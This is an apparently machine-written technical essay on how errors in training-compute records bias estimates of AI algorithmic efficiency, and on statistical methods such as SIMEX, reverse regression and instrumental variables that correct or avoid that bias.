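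Compute error alone probably can't explain the whole gap between 3× and 16× per year. To do so, it would have to lower the minimum recorded compute by an extra factor of 28 over two years. With Likely errors, a line that started with one model would need about 70 models with equal true compute by the end. Nearly that many models had passed the lowest performance levels, but their true compute varied widely, so only a few were close to the minimum. A large error in GPT-4's figure could add to the bias on the four lowest lines, but not on the others.

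Scher also compared two Alibaba models that should have fairly accurate compute figures. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with an eleventh of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of about 47× per year. If the compute ratio were off by a factor of 1.5, the gain would still be at least 24× per year. But he chose this pair partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency. The newer model also used about seven times as many tokens to answer the index's questions, so some of the saving in training compute required more compute when the model was used.

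Scher and his critic made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached level 65 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the model that reached that level with the least compute would use 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic predicted about 3 × 10^23. These differ by a factor of 1.6, which is less than one standard deviation for a Confident record, so it would be hard to tell the forecasts apart even with a good compute estimate.

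### Why one study gives both 6× and 20×

The *Rosetta Stone* study by Ho and colleagues has a main estimate of 6× per year, while its ordinary regression on compute and date, which uses compute differently, gives 20×.

The main method estimates β from the LLaMA families, then fits a line to the algorithm quality of frontier models over time. A model's algorithm quality is its capability minus β times its log compute, so compute is part of the outcome variable. A random error of u in log compute changes a model's estimated quality by −βu, which adds noise to the trend but does not bias it. The method's main weakness is that it estimates β from only 12 models.

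In the ordinary regression, compute is an explanatory variable, so random errors in it do attenuate its coefficient, β. The date coefficient is 0.37, compared with 0.297 in the main method. A rate of 20× per year then implies a β of 0.37/ln 20 = 0.12, compared with 0.168 in the main method. The lower β accounts for a little over half of the difference between the two rates (in logs), and the higher date coefficient accounts for the rest.

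Attenuation would produce this pattern. A reliability ratio of 0.73, which would turn 6× per year into 20×, would reduce β from 0.168 to 0.12 and raise the date coefficient from 0.297 to 0.36, almost exactly the fitted value.

However, the match in the date coefficient adds little evidence. Both methods imply a total rise in capability of about 0.55 units per year, so any explanation for a lower β would also predict a higher date coefficient. The true β might be 0.12, the value for the LLaMA 3.1 family, or developers with better algorithms might have used less compute, which would lower the regression's estimate of β.

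The errors are probably large enough to explain part of the gap. If true compute varies around its trend by one order of magnitude, classical errors of the Confident size would raise a trend of 6× per year to only 8×, and errors of the Likely size would raise it to 20×. An even mix would give about 13×. Any Berkson errors in the records would reduce the effect.

Selecting the models with the least recorded compute may affect another of the study's results. Ho and colleagues' estimate rose from 6× to 9× per year when they fitted the line to the models with the best algorithm quality at each date instead of the most capable models. A model whose compute is understated appears to have better algorithms than it does, so this choice tends to select models whose recorded compute is too low. The increase is a factor of 1.5 per year, within the range of 1.3 to 1.6 in the example with 3 to 10 candidates.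 Some of the increase could be real, because the most efficient models aren't always the most capable.

### Direct observation in the same study

The study's median of about 10× per year is based on fixed-capability lines from ten overlapping windows of 6 to 12 models each. Ho and colleagues, like Scher, kept only models that used less compute than any earlier model in the window.

The results depend heavily on where a window starts. The window from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300× per year, and the one from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10×. These two windows share two-thirds of their range, and the 0.1-unit shift between them is only about two months of progress at the frontier. Neighbouring windows contain many of the same models, so the ten estimates are far from independent.

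Performance also varies slightly within a window. With a β of 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute. If models were spread evenly across the window, this would add scatter of about 0.22 orders of magnitude, not much less than the error in a Confident estimate. Choosing the models that used the least compute also favours those near the bottom of the window, which needed less because they were less capable.

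Ho and colleagues considered these estimates less reliable than their main one and put them in an appendix. Scher was unconvinced because the lines use more models than the 12 that determine β. His critic replied that the problem was the spread of the results, not the number of models. Both methods have a serious weakness. Random errors in compute affect the short lines more, while an unrepresentative β affects the main method more.

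A second kind of direct observation holds training compute, rather than capability, roughly fixed. Ho and colleagues grouped models with similar training compute and measured how fast capability rose within each group. Across 19 groups, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units per year, with a median of about 0.4. Dividing the median by a β of 0.168 and exponentiating gives an efficiency gain of about 11× per year.

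Attenuation occurs here too, because recorded compute determines each model's group. Each group extends a factor of √2 either side of its centre, or 0.15 orders of magnitude, which is half the standard deviation of a Confident error. Many models could therefore be in the wrong group. Since compute grows over time, a later model in a given group is more likely than an earlier one to have used more compute than recorded. The capability it gained from that extra compute then looks like algorithmic progress.

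All the study's methods use many of the same compute records, so an error that changes over time could move every estimate in the same direction. The broad agreement between the methods, which the study cites as some reassurance, might not reveal such an error.

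## How published rates moved when the data were revised

Ho and colleagues rechecked the dataset for their 2024 language-model study between the preprint and the conference version, and fixed the errors they found. After these corrections, the doubling time from their main equation fell from 8.4 months to 6.1, which raised the estimated efficiency gain from 2.7× to 3.9× per year.

### Before and after the dataset review

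Ho and colleagues published two kinds of estimate in each version, one from their main equation and one that combines the results of several equations.

| Estimate | Version | Interval | Doubling time, months | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main equation | Preprint | 95% | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Main equation | Conference | 95% | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 3.9× (1.8× to 32×) |
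| Main equation | Conference | 90% | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Combined | Preprint | 95% | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Combined | Conference | 95% | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 3.0× (1.4× to 10,000×) |
| Combined | Conference | 90% | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0× (1.4× to 130×) |

The intervals are easy to mix up because the preprint used 95% intervals and the conference version mostly uses 90%. The conference version also labels the range from 1.7 to 22.5 months as 95% in the main results and as 90% in an appendix. The 90% label must be correct, because a footnote gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months, next to the preprint's 95% interval. In the conference version's abstract, Ho and colleagues round the range to 2 to 22 months and also label it 90%.

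The change in the combined estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the data corrections, because the method of combining fits also changed. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues pooled the ten fits that best predicted held-out models, which could include the same equation several times with different settings. In the conference version, they pooled one fit from each equation to better represent the disagreement between equations.

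The main equation stayed the same, so the shift in its estimate is better evidence of the review's effect, though Ho and colleagues call the review only "one reason" for the changes in their results. Chance in the resampling cannot plausibly explain the shift of 2.3 months, because each median comes from 100 resamples and should have a standard error of about 0.3 months.

Neither the preprint nor the conference version lists the corrected records. Both describe 231 usable models, 103 of them transformers, so the review probably changed values more than it changed which models were included. The number of models without an epoch count rose from about 90 in the preprint to about 100 in the conference version, which suggests that the team removed some epoch figures it no longer trusted. Epochs don't affect the main estimate, because it defines training data as dataset size.

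### A small change in one exponent

Nearly all of the shift comes from the scaling exponent for data, β_D:

| Coefficient | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter exponent, β_N | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Data exponent, β_D | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Yearly data-efficiency rate, δ_D | 0.036 | 0.038 |

The yearly rate for parameters is close to zero in both versions, so the doubling time for data efficiency largely determines the overall result. It fell from 9.2 months with the preprint's values to 6.6 months with the conference version's. Changing β_D alone would have lowered it to 6.9 months, and changing δ_D alone only to 8.8 months.

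A change of 0.01 in β_D, about one standard error, has a large effect on the efficiency rate because the rate is calculated by dividing by β_D, which is small. The lower exponent also helps explain why the 95% interval for the doubling time widened after the corrections. Its upper bound was 3.2 times its lower bound in the preprint and 6.2 times in the conference version.

Removing random errors from a single compute variable should raise its exponent and lower the estimated efficiency rate. Here the rate rose, which can happen with two inputs because errors in parameter counts cause some of N's effect to be attributed to D. Correcting those counts would raise β_N and lower β_D, and both moved that way. But both changes are within about a standard error, and the team may have fixed mistakes that weren't random, so the pattern is only weak evidence about the kind of errors it found.

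### Robustness checks moved together

Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with several variations on the main equation. These are the median doubling times in months:

| Variation | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Best split of compute between N and D | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Floor added to the loss | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Term for vocabulary size added | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Correlation between models from the same paper | 8.1 | 4.5 |

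For the second row, they calculated how much doubling the compute would lower the loss if developers divided it optimally between parameters and data, and then how long algorithmic progress would take to lower the loss by the same amount. For the last row, they kept all the models from each paper instead of at most three, and estimated how strongly their errors were correlated.

The preprint's five estimates of the doubling time were all about eight months, within 0.8 months of one another. The revision changed each of them by 2.3 to 3.6 months. The original estimates were close because they used the same records, so comparing them couldn't reveal errors in those records.

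About 85% of the models in the conference version had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text. Refitting the equation to these models alone gave 5.7 months, 0.4 months less than the main estimate. Dropping the other models therefore changed the estimate much less than the revisions between versions did.

The revision also weakened the case for the main equation. In the preprint, its mean squared error on held-out models was 0.0486, almost the same as the 0.0485 of the best alternative, which gives each benchmark its own rate of progress. In the conference version, the main equation's error was 0.048 and the alternative's was 0.042, about 13% lower. Ho and colleagues still describe the two as performing essentially equally well, and kept the main equation because it is simpler and gives a single rate.

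The estimated share of performance gains due to algorithms changed less consistently. The revision raised it from 25% to 33% for the gains between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-2, but only from 7.2% to 7.4% for those between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The overall range is 5–40% in both versions.

The difference matters more in long extrapolations. Over nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months implies an efficiency gain of about 7,400×, and one of 6.1 months implies about 210,000×. Both versions of the paper quote a gain of 22,000×, which corresponds to the conference version's combined estimate of 7.5 months.

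### Fixed-performance trends and individual innovations

Other results in the paper changed as well, for a mixture of reasons:

| Result | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at Megatron-LM's level | 14.9 months | 11.7 months |
| Doubling time at GPT-2's level | 5.9 months | Not given |
| Doubling time at Gopher's level | 6.9 months | Not given |
| Doubling time at ALiBi's level | Not given | 16.6 months |
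| Gain from the transformer | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×) | 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×) |
| Gain from Chinchilla scaling | 1.75× to 4× | 1.25× to 1.6× |

Doubling times for the four fixed-performance trends ranged from 6 to 15 months before the revision and from 11 to 17 months after it. This apparent slowdown comes mostly from using different reference models. Only the trend for Megatron-LM, an NVIDIA language model, appears in both versions, and it covers the same range of loss in each. Its estimated rate of progress rose from 1.7× to 2.0× per year.

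The conference version also seems to contain a new unit error. It gives cross-entropy ranges of 2.87 to 3.06 for the Megatron-LM line and 1.18 to 1.34 for the ALiBi line, but these ranges should overlap because three models, including ALiBi itself, are on both lines. The ALiBi range makes sense as the base-10 logarithm of perplexity, which would mean perplexities of about 15 to 22 and cross-entropies of 2.7 to 3.1. The mislabeling doesn't affect the slope, but anyone who copied the range as a loss would be badly wrong. The two lines also aren't independent, because they share models.

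The dataset review can't have changed the estimated gain from Chinchilla scaling, because that calculation doesn't use the historical dataset. Ho and colleagues took the older scaling law from Kaplan and the newer one from Hoffmann, found the lowest loss each predicts for a given compute budget, and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. The low end of each range is for models the size of GPT-2, and the high end is for models the size of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. The old and new ranges don't overlap, and Ho and colleagues don't explain the change.

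Some published figures were not updated after the revision. On Epoch AI's website, the summary by Ho and colleagues still gives a doubling time of 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14, and equates Chinchilla scaling with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. With the revised gain and a doubling time of 6.1 months, Chinchilla scaling would equal only 2 to 4 months of progress. The conclusion of the conference version also repeats the preprint's interval for the transformer, rounded to 3× to 46×.

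### The bug in the code

Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code. In his 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Ho writes that it "didn't change the numbers very much", but he doesn't describe the bug or give results with and without the fix. It's unclear whether the conference version includes the fix, so fixing the bug could account for a small part of the shift from 8.4 to 6.1 months.

Whitfill described a selection bias, separate from the bug, that he thought might make the published rate nine times too high. That figure is doubtful, but it is much larger than the effect of the dataset review, which raised g by about 38%.

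Ho's survey reports the study's result as 3× per year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, and attributes the interval to updated data. Those bounds correspond to doubling times of about 22 months and 2 months, which match the 90% interval in the conference abstract. The survey's interval therefore appears to be that 90% interval, mislabeled as 95%. The actual 95% interval for the combined estimate is far wider.

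### Estimates of compute growth

Researchers need the growth rate of training compute, γ, to work out how much progress came from scale and how much from algorithms. Ho and colleagues combined their efficiency estimate with a six-month doubling time for compute and concluded that scale accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

The doubling time came from Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Four years earlier, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, had estimated 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* updated the trend in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the current figure for frontier language models, last updated in November 2026. The last column of the table shows the share of effective compute growth that would come from scale if algorithms improved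 3× per year:

| Estimate | Models | Period | Compute growth per year | Share from scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 12× | 69% |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 57% |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 43% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 56% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 by compute at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 60% |
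| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top 5 language models by compute | Since 2020 | 5× | 59% |

The largest revision, from 12× to 4.4× per year, came mainly from using a different sample. Sevilla and colleagues attribute it to OpenAI having used few systems and assumed a single trend. The choice of years doesn't seem enough to explain it, because their own doubling time of 5.6 months changes only to 5.7 if they start in 2012, and to 5.3 if they use only models from 2010 to 2016.

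OpenAI's study period also ended soon after AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system that used an exceptional amount of compute, mostly to generate games to learn from. Alex Lyzhov later compared 2017 with 2020, found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and put the doubling time at more than two years. AlphaGo Zero therefore made growth look fast in OpenAI's study, where it came near the end of the period, and slow in Lyzhov's, where it came at the start.

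In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that recent frontier training compute grew 3.3× per year with AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master included, and 4.2× per year without them. It did not correct the two models' recorded compute for either estimate.

The fall from 4.4× to 4.1× is harder to explain because Epoch AI didn't separate the effect of new records from that of corrected ones. It had more than tripled the number of compute estimates and added two years of models. A slowdown in those two years probably wasn't the cause, since growth after the earlier analysis was also estimated at 4.4× per year, though that estimate is very uncertain. Adding more models from earlier years could have flattened the trend. By September 2025, the figure for notable models since 2010 was back at 4.4×, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

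The definition of a large-scale model had a larger effect. Epoch AI's 2022 method identified large-scale models by how far their compute was above that of other models from around the same time. Applying it to the 2024 data gives growth of 3.7× per year, compared with 5.3× for models that were in the top ten by compute when they came out. Epoch AI now uses the top five, but that change should matter little, because every cut-off from five to twenty gave between 5.2× and 5.4× in the 2024 data.

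If the errors are random, correcting individual records should have little effect on a trend this long. Random errors don't bias the slope, just as they don't in a fixed-performance trend. If all 333 records had errors of the Likely size and the models' dates had a standard deviation of three years, the errors alone would give the growth rate a 95% interval of only about 5% either way.

The entries for some important models have also been stable. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP in its 2024 article and later at 2.1 × 10^25. Individual corrections matter much more in short trends fitted to a few models, as they did for Scher's estimates.

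### Revisions compared with the stated intervals

Ho and colleagues point out that the changes from their dataset review were well within their original uncertainty ranges. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those ranges show how much the estimate might vary with a different sample of models. Both versions used largely the same models, so the estimate should hardly have moved if the records had been accurate and the code unchanged.

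On a log scale, the shift from 8.4 to 6.1 months is about 1.1 times the standard error implied by the preprint's interval. If errors in the records typically add that much uncertainty, independent of the sampling uncertainty, the preprint's 95% interval should have been about 1.5 times as wide on that scale, running from roughly 3.4 to 19 months instead of 4.5 to 14.3. One revision is too little evidence to set the adjustment precisely, and the review may have missed some errors.

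The narrowest intervals for compute growth are the least likely to contain the estimate after a change of definition. Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for frontier language models grows 5× per year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. In the 2024 data, the interval was 3.4× to 4.0× for large-scale models under the old definition and 4.9× to 5.7× for the top ten. The two 2024 intervals don't overlap, even though both come from the same database.

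## Corrections for uncertain compute and methods that avoid it

Most published intervals for efficiency rates come from bootstrapping, which resamples the models but doesn't remove attenuation. Some analysts also multiply each compute estimate by a random factor before refitting. Sevilla and colleagues did this in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples for their trends in training compute, drawing the factors from between 1/2 and 2, evenly on a log scale. They chose this range because it matched the differences they had found when estimating a few models' compute in two ways. The factor has a standard deviation of 0.17 orders of magnitude, about three-fifths of the error in a Confident record.

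The step is harmless in that study because compute is the regression's outcome, and random noise in an outcome doesn't bias the slope. It makes the interval slightly too wide because the errors already in the records also add to the scatter. If the models scatter around the trend by one order of magnitude, the extra width is only about 1.5%.

In a regression of performance on compute, the same step makes the bias worse, because it adds a second error to the one already in the records. Consider a sample with these properties, which the later examples also use:

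- Efficiency really improves 3× per year and compute grows 4.5× per year.
- The scaling exponent β is 0.20.
- True compute varies around its trend by one order of magnitude.
- Every record has a classical error of the Likely size (0.61 orders of magnitude).

The ordinary regression gives 7.9× per year. If an analyst tries to account for the uncertainty by perturbing every figure with another error of the Likely size, the average estimate rises to 21×.

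### Corrections that need the size of the error

The simplest correction is to divide the estimated β by the reliability ratio λ. If W is the variance of recorded log compute around its trend and σ² is the error variance, then

λ = 1 − σ²/W

corrected g = λ × (estimated g + γ) − γ

In the example, λ is 0.73 and the corrected rate is 3× per year, but the accuracy of this correction depends on the value of σ. Assuming errors of the Confident size would reduce the uncorrected 7.9× only to 6.3×, while assuming errors of the Speculative size would reduce it to 0.9×, which would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

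The type of error matters as much as its size. If half the records had Berkson errors, the ordinary regression would give 5.4×, and a correction that treated all the errors as classical would overshoot to 1.7×. Even with the correct λ, the correction reduces precision, because dividing β by 0.73 makes its standard error 37% larger.

Simulation–extrapolation, or SIMEX, which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994, is useful when there is no convenient formula for λ. It uses the same random perturbation that did harm above, but at several strengths:

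1. Add random errors with variance σ² to the recorded figures, refit the equation many times and average the results.
2. Repeat with larger and smaller added errors.
3. Plot the average estimate against the added variance, and extend the curve back to the point where the total error variance would be zero.

The records already contain errors with variance σ², so that point is at an added variance of −σ². The example gives these results:

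| Added error variance | Estimated β | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 7.9× |
| σ² | 0.115 | 21× |
| 2σ² | 0.095 | 54× |
| −σ², extending a quadratic curve | 0.188 | 3.5× |
| −σ², extending a straight line through 1/β | 0.200 | 3× |

The last row is exact because, in this regression, 1/β rises linearly with the error variance. In other equations the right curve is unknown. A quadratic is a common choice, but it tends to remove only part of the bias.

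SIMEX would suit the 2024 language-model equation of Ho and colleagues, because an analyst could perturb each model's parameter and token counts and rerun the existing code. SIMEX can also use a different error size for each confidence grade. It would be less effective against the bias from keeping only the models with the lowest estimated compute in a fixed-performance trend. That bias grows with the standard deviation of the errors, so it falls steeply as the variance approaches zero. If the candidates all used the same true compute, a quadratic through the three points above would remove only about half of the bias.

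### Regressing in both directions

When nobody knows the size of the errors, it's still possible to put bounds on the efficiency rate. The ordinary regression of performance on compute overstates g + γ:

forward estimate of g + γ = (g + γ)/λ

Now swap the variables and regress recorded log compute on performance and date. Let s² be the variance of the residual e, the scatter in performance that compute and date don't explain. Around the time trends, the covariance of compute and performance is βV, where V is the variance of true log compute, and the variance of performance is β²V + s². The coefficient on performance is therefore

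b = βV / (β²V + s²)

If performance had no scatter, b would be 1/β. Any scatter makes b smaller through attenuation, because performance is now the noisy explanatory variable.

The date coefficient is the part of compute's yearly growth that rising performance doesn't account for. Performance rises by β(g + γ) per year, so the coefficient is γ − bβ(g + γ). Efficiency is the yearly fall in compute at fixed performance, so the estimate of g is minus this coefficient:

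reverse estimate of g + γ = κ(g + γ), where κ = β²V / (β²V + s²)

Since neither κ nor λ can exceed 1, the true value of g + γ lies between the two estimates. Subtracting γ from both gives bounds on g. If performance in the example scatters with a standard deviation of 0.28, the reverse regression gives 1.5× per year and the forward one gives 7.9×.

Ragnar Frisch derived bounds of this kind in 1934. They are narrower when compute and performance are more closely correlated after accounting for the date. The reverse estimate of g + γ equals the forward estimate multiplied by the squared partial correlation. In the example, the squared partial correlation is 0.53, which is fairly strong, but the bounds still differ by a factor of five.

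In 1984, Klepper and Leamer extended the result to several noisy variables. For an equation with both N and D, an analyst would run three regressions, using performance, log N and log D in turn as the outcome, and solve each one for performance. If the coefficients on N and D have the same signs in all three, the true coefficients lie in the triangle whose corners are the three estimates. If the signs differ, the data alone give no finite bounds. The signs could easily differ for historical models, because N and D tend to rise together.

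The bounds still hold under Berkson errors, in which case the true value equals the upper bound. They fail if developers with more compute also have better algorithms. If developers with ten times the usual compute for the date have algorithms 3.2 times as efficient, the forward regression in the example gives an upper bound of 2.4× per year, which is below the true 3×. The bounds also fail when compute is inferred from benchmark scores, because the errors then depend on performance. If the average error drifts over time, both bounds shift by the same amount in the same direction.

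Deming regression picks a single estimate between the bounds. It fits the line while allowing for scatter in both variables, and needs only the ratio of the two variances, r = s²/σ². Let P be the variance of performance around its trend and S its covariance with recorded log compute. Then

estimated β = [P − rW + √((P − rW)² + 4rS²)] / (2S)

Setting r very high assigns all the scatter to performance and gives the forward regression, while setting it to zero gives the reverse regression. In the example, the correct r gives an estimate of 3× per year.

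s² includes real differences in developers' algorithms as well as noise in benchmark scores, so setting r from benchmark noise alone makes it too small. If benchmark noise had half the standard deviation of the full scatter, r would be four times too small and the estimate would fall to 1.8× per year. Historical data include many of these algorithmic differences, so Deming regression probably isn't a safe default.

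### Two estimates of the same model's compute

An operation count and a hardware estimate are two measurements of a model's training compute. If their errors are independent, an analyst can correct the attenuation without knowing the size of either error.

Let w₁ be the log of the operation count and w₂ the log of the hardware estimate, both measured around their time trends. The errors in w₁ make it vary too much, but w₂ doesn't share those errors, so the covariance of w₁ and w₂ is just V. The covariance of w₂ with performance is βV. Dividing one by the other gives

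estimated β = cov(w₂, y) / cov(w₂, w₁) = β

Economists call w₂ an instrument for w₁. The analyst first predicts the operation count from the hardware estimate and the date, then uses the predicted value in the performance regression.

The estimate of β can depend on which measurement serves as the instrument. A hardware estimate based on typical values for utilisation and number format has mostly Berkson errors, which don't bias β when the hardware estimate is the instrument. If the other measurement is the instrument instead, β comes out too high. In that case, Berkson errors of the Likely size would make a true rate of 3× per year appear as 1.1×.

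The method also fails when the two estimates share an error. Both might omit the same stage of training, or whoever made them might have adjusted one to agree with the other. If shared errors made up half of the error variance in the example, the method would still give 4.9× per year instead of 3×.

The larger problem is that only well-documented models allow both estimates, so the method is least available for closed frontier models, where errors matter most. Recording both estimates whenever possible would still be worthwhile, because the gap between them measures the error directly, while a grade depends on someone's judgement.

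### Bayesian models of true compute

A Bayesian model can treat each model's true compute as an unknown and estimate it together with the efficiency rate. The simplest version has three parts:

- Recorded log compute is true log compute plus an error whose spread depends on the record's grade.
- True log compute follows a trend over time, with some variation around it.
- Performance depends on true log compute and the date.

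Fitting all three together pulls the estimates for uncertain records towards the typical compute for their date. Suppose a record is ten times the typical figure and true compute varies by one order of magnitude. Before performance is considered, the best estimate is 8.4 times the typical figure for a Confident record, 5.4 times for a Likely one and 3.5 times for a Speculative one. A good performance score then raises the estimate, and a bad one lowers it.

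Drawing plausible values of true compute from the first two parts, then running the ordinary regression on each set of draws, does not correct the estimate. Because the values are drawn without regard to performance, their relationship with it is too weak. In the example, the average estimate is 7.9× per year, the same as with no correction.

This approach can include Berkson errors, missing figures and separate rules for each estimation method. But if all the distributions are normal, the data can't show whether a sample has large errors or large real variation in compute. The error sizes therefore have to come from the grades, and the result will be wrong if the grades are. Detecting a drift in the average error also requires some records whose compute is known accurately.

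Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian model for its capability index in November 2026. Barry and Álvarez (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Both advantages concern capability scores. Epoch AI lists scores from 59 benchmarks as the index's inputs, and no compute figures. The original framework by Ho and colleagues also used no information about compute or time.

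The new intervals could help in fitting a Deming regression or a full Bayesian model by showing how much of the scatter in performance is noise, but they don't correct for errors in the compute figures used to estimate efficiency. No 2026 study seems to have estimated an efficiency rate while treating each model's true compute as unknown.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deals with uncertainty at a later stage, by pooling four published measures of efficiency progress. It gives half the weight to a rate based on prices and a sixth to each of the others. Pooling allows for disagreement between methods, but any bias in a published rate carries over into the pooled estimate.

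### Retraining old methods

Researchers can also avoid reconstructed compute figures by retraining old and new methods and counting the operations. Hernandez and Brown did this for most of their image classifiers. They point out that training efficiency is easy to measure because every experiment already produces a learning curve, which shows how much training a model needed to reach a given performance.

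*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies the idea to language models. Its team measured operations by running a profiler on one batch and scaling up to the full run. They first took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. These are the gains in training efficiency from some of the newer components:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
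|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| Newer placement of normalisation (before attention instead of after) | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.87× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

Replacing four components at once made a 1.33× difference, much less than the 3.43× predicted by multiplying the gains from separate tests. Combining the gains claimed for individual innovations would therefore exaggerate progress.

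The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before them, at a range of sizes. The modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. The part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, an LSTM needs a 24-fold increase in compute to match a tenfold increase in a transformer's, so the efficiency gap grows by a factor of 2.4 with each such increase.

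One version of the paper extrapolated this gap to the compute of 2023 models and added estimates for mixture-of-experts designs and Chinchilla scaling, which gave a total gain of 6,930× since 2012, or 2.23× per year. The revised total is 3,360×, or 2.1× per year.

Compute is known accurately in these experiments, but their results must be extrapolated very far. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The extrapolation for 2023 goes to about 10^22 FLOP, and the one for 2025 to 2 × 10^23, a million times the compute of the largest experiment.

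The team tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction:

| How the curve was changed | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss at 10^16 FLOP kept fixed | 485× to 35,860× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| Fitted coefficient kept fixed | 17× to 2.16 million× | 1.3× to 3.8× |

The first row is more reasonable because it keeps the curve close to the measured results, while the second also changes the predicted losses within the range of the experiments. The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, much smaller than 25% of the gap. But large LSTMs have had far less tuning than large transformers, and the team acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might scale differently. The statistical error doesn't cover that possibility.

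The team also needs historical compute for the final step, which uses estimates of how much compute models used each year to convert a scale-dependent gain into a yearly rate. Errors in these estimates have a small effect. If the 2023 figure were wrong by a factor of three, the transformer–LSTM gap would change by about 1.5× and the yearly rate by only 4%.

More fundamentally, the rate depends on the method chosen as the reference. A series of ever larger modern transformers with the same algorithm appears to improve by 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to other transformers. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data and tokenizers, so their total could be too low for reasons unrelated to measurement error.

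### Estimates from prices

Prices offer a way to study efficiency without any training compute figures. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. They then regressed the log of this cost on performance and date, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The table gives the yearly fall in cost at fixed performance, with 90% intervals:

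| Sample | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Price frontier, all models | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) |
| Price frontier, open-weight models | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) |
| All models | 3.8× (2.1× to 6.8×) | 7.0× (3.7× to 13.2×) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2× (0.6× to 2.4×) | 2.7× (1.4× to 5.2×) |

Their headline figure of about 3× per year for algorithms comes from the second row. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Dividing by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves 3.2× for GPQA Diamond and 3.3× for AIME.

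The hardware adjustment seems slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% per year, but the title of the Epoch AI article they cite gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23%. With this correction, the two rates become 3.5× and 3.6×.

The choice of sample matters much more. The price frontier excludes any model that an earlier one beats on both price and performance, so it tends to keep models with unusually low recorded costs, as does a fixed-performance trend that keeps only the cheapest models. When the sample includes all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, prices fall by less than hardware improvements alone would predict, which would imply no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the models off the frontier were optimising for other qualities, such as speed or different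 abilities.

Price is the outcome here, so random errors in it don't bias the rate. But this is the reverse regression, which gives the lower bound if costs in the sample are rising. Gundlach and colleagues also publish the forward regression, with performance as the outcome. For all models on the price frontier, its coefficients imply that cost falls about 16× per year on GPQA Diamond and 29× on AIME, compared with 5.3× and 11.7× in the table. (This calculation takes the logs of price as base 10, which is needed to match the reported R² values.) These aren't strict bounds because the models were selected for being on the frontier, but the choice of regression direction clearly matters as much as it does for compute.

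Prices also contain errors, some of them systematic. Gundlach and colleagues took old prices from archived web pages, many of which failed to load. They dropped cases where a model's price rose, reasoning that cheap providers had stopped offering it. This may be right, but removing only increases can make prices appear to fall faster. Models whose prices changed also appear more than once, so the 138 price records for GPQA Diamond come from 93 models.

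The bigger limitation is that the cost of running a model differs from the cost of training it. A developer can train a small model for longer, which uses more training compute but makes the model cheaper to run. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts the 3× figure only as a measure of running efficiency. The figure's similarity to the 3× per year from the 2024 language-model study is therefore weak support for either number.

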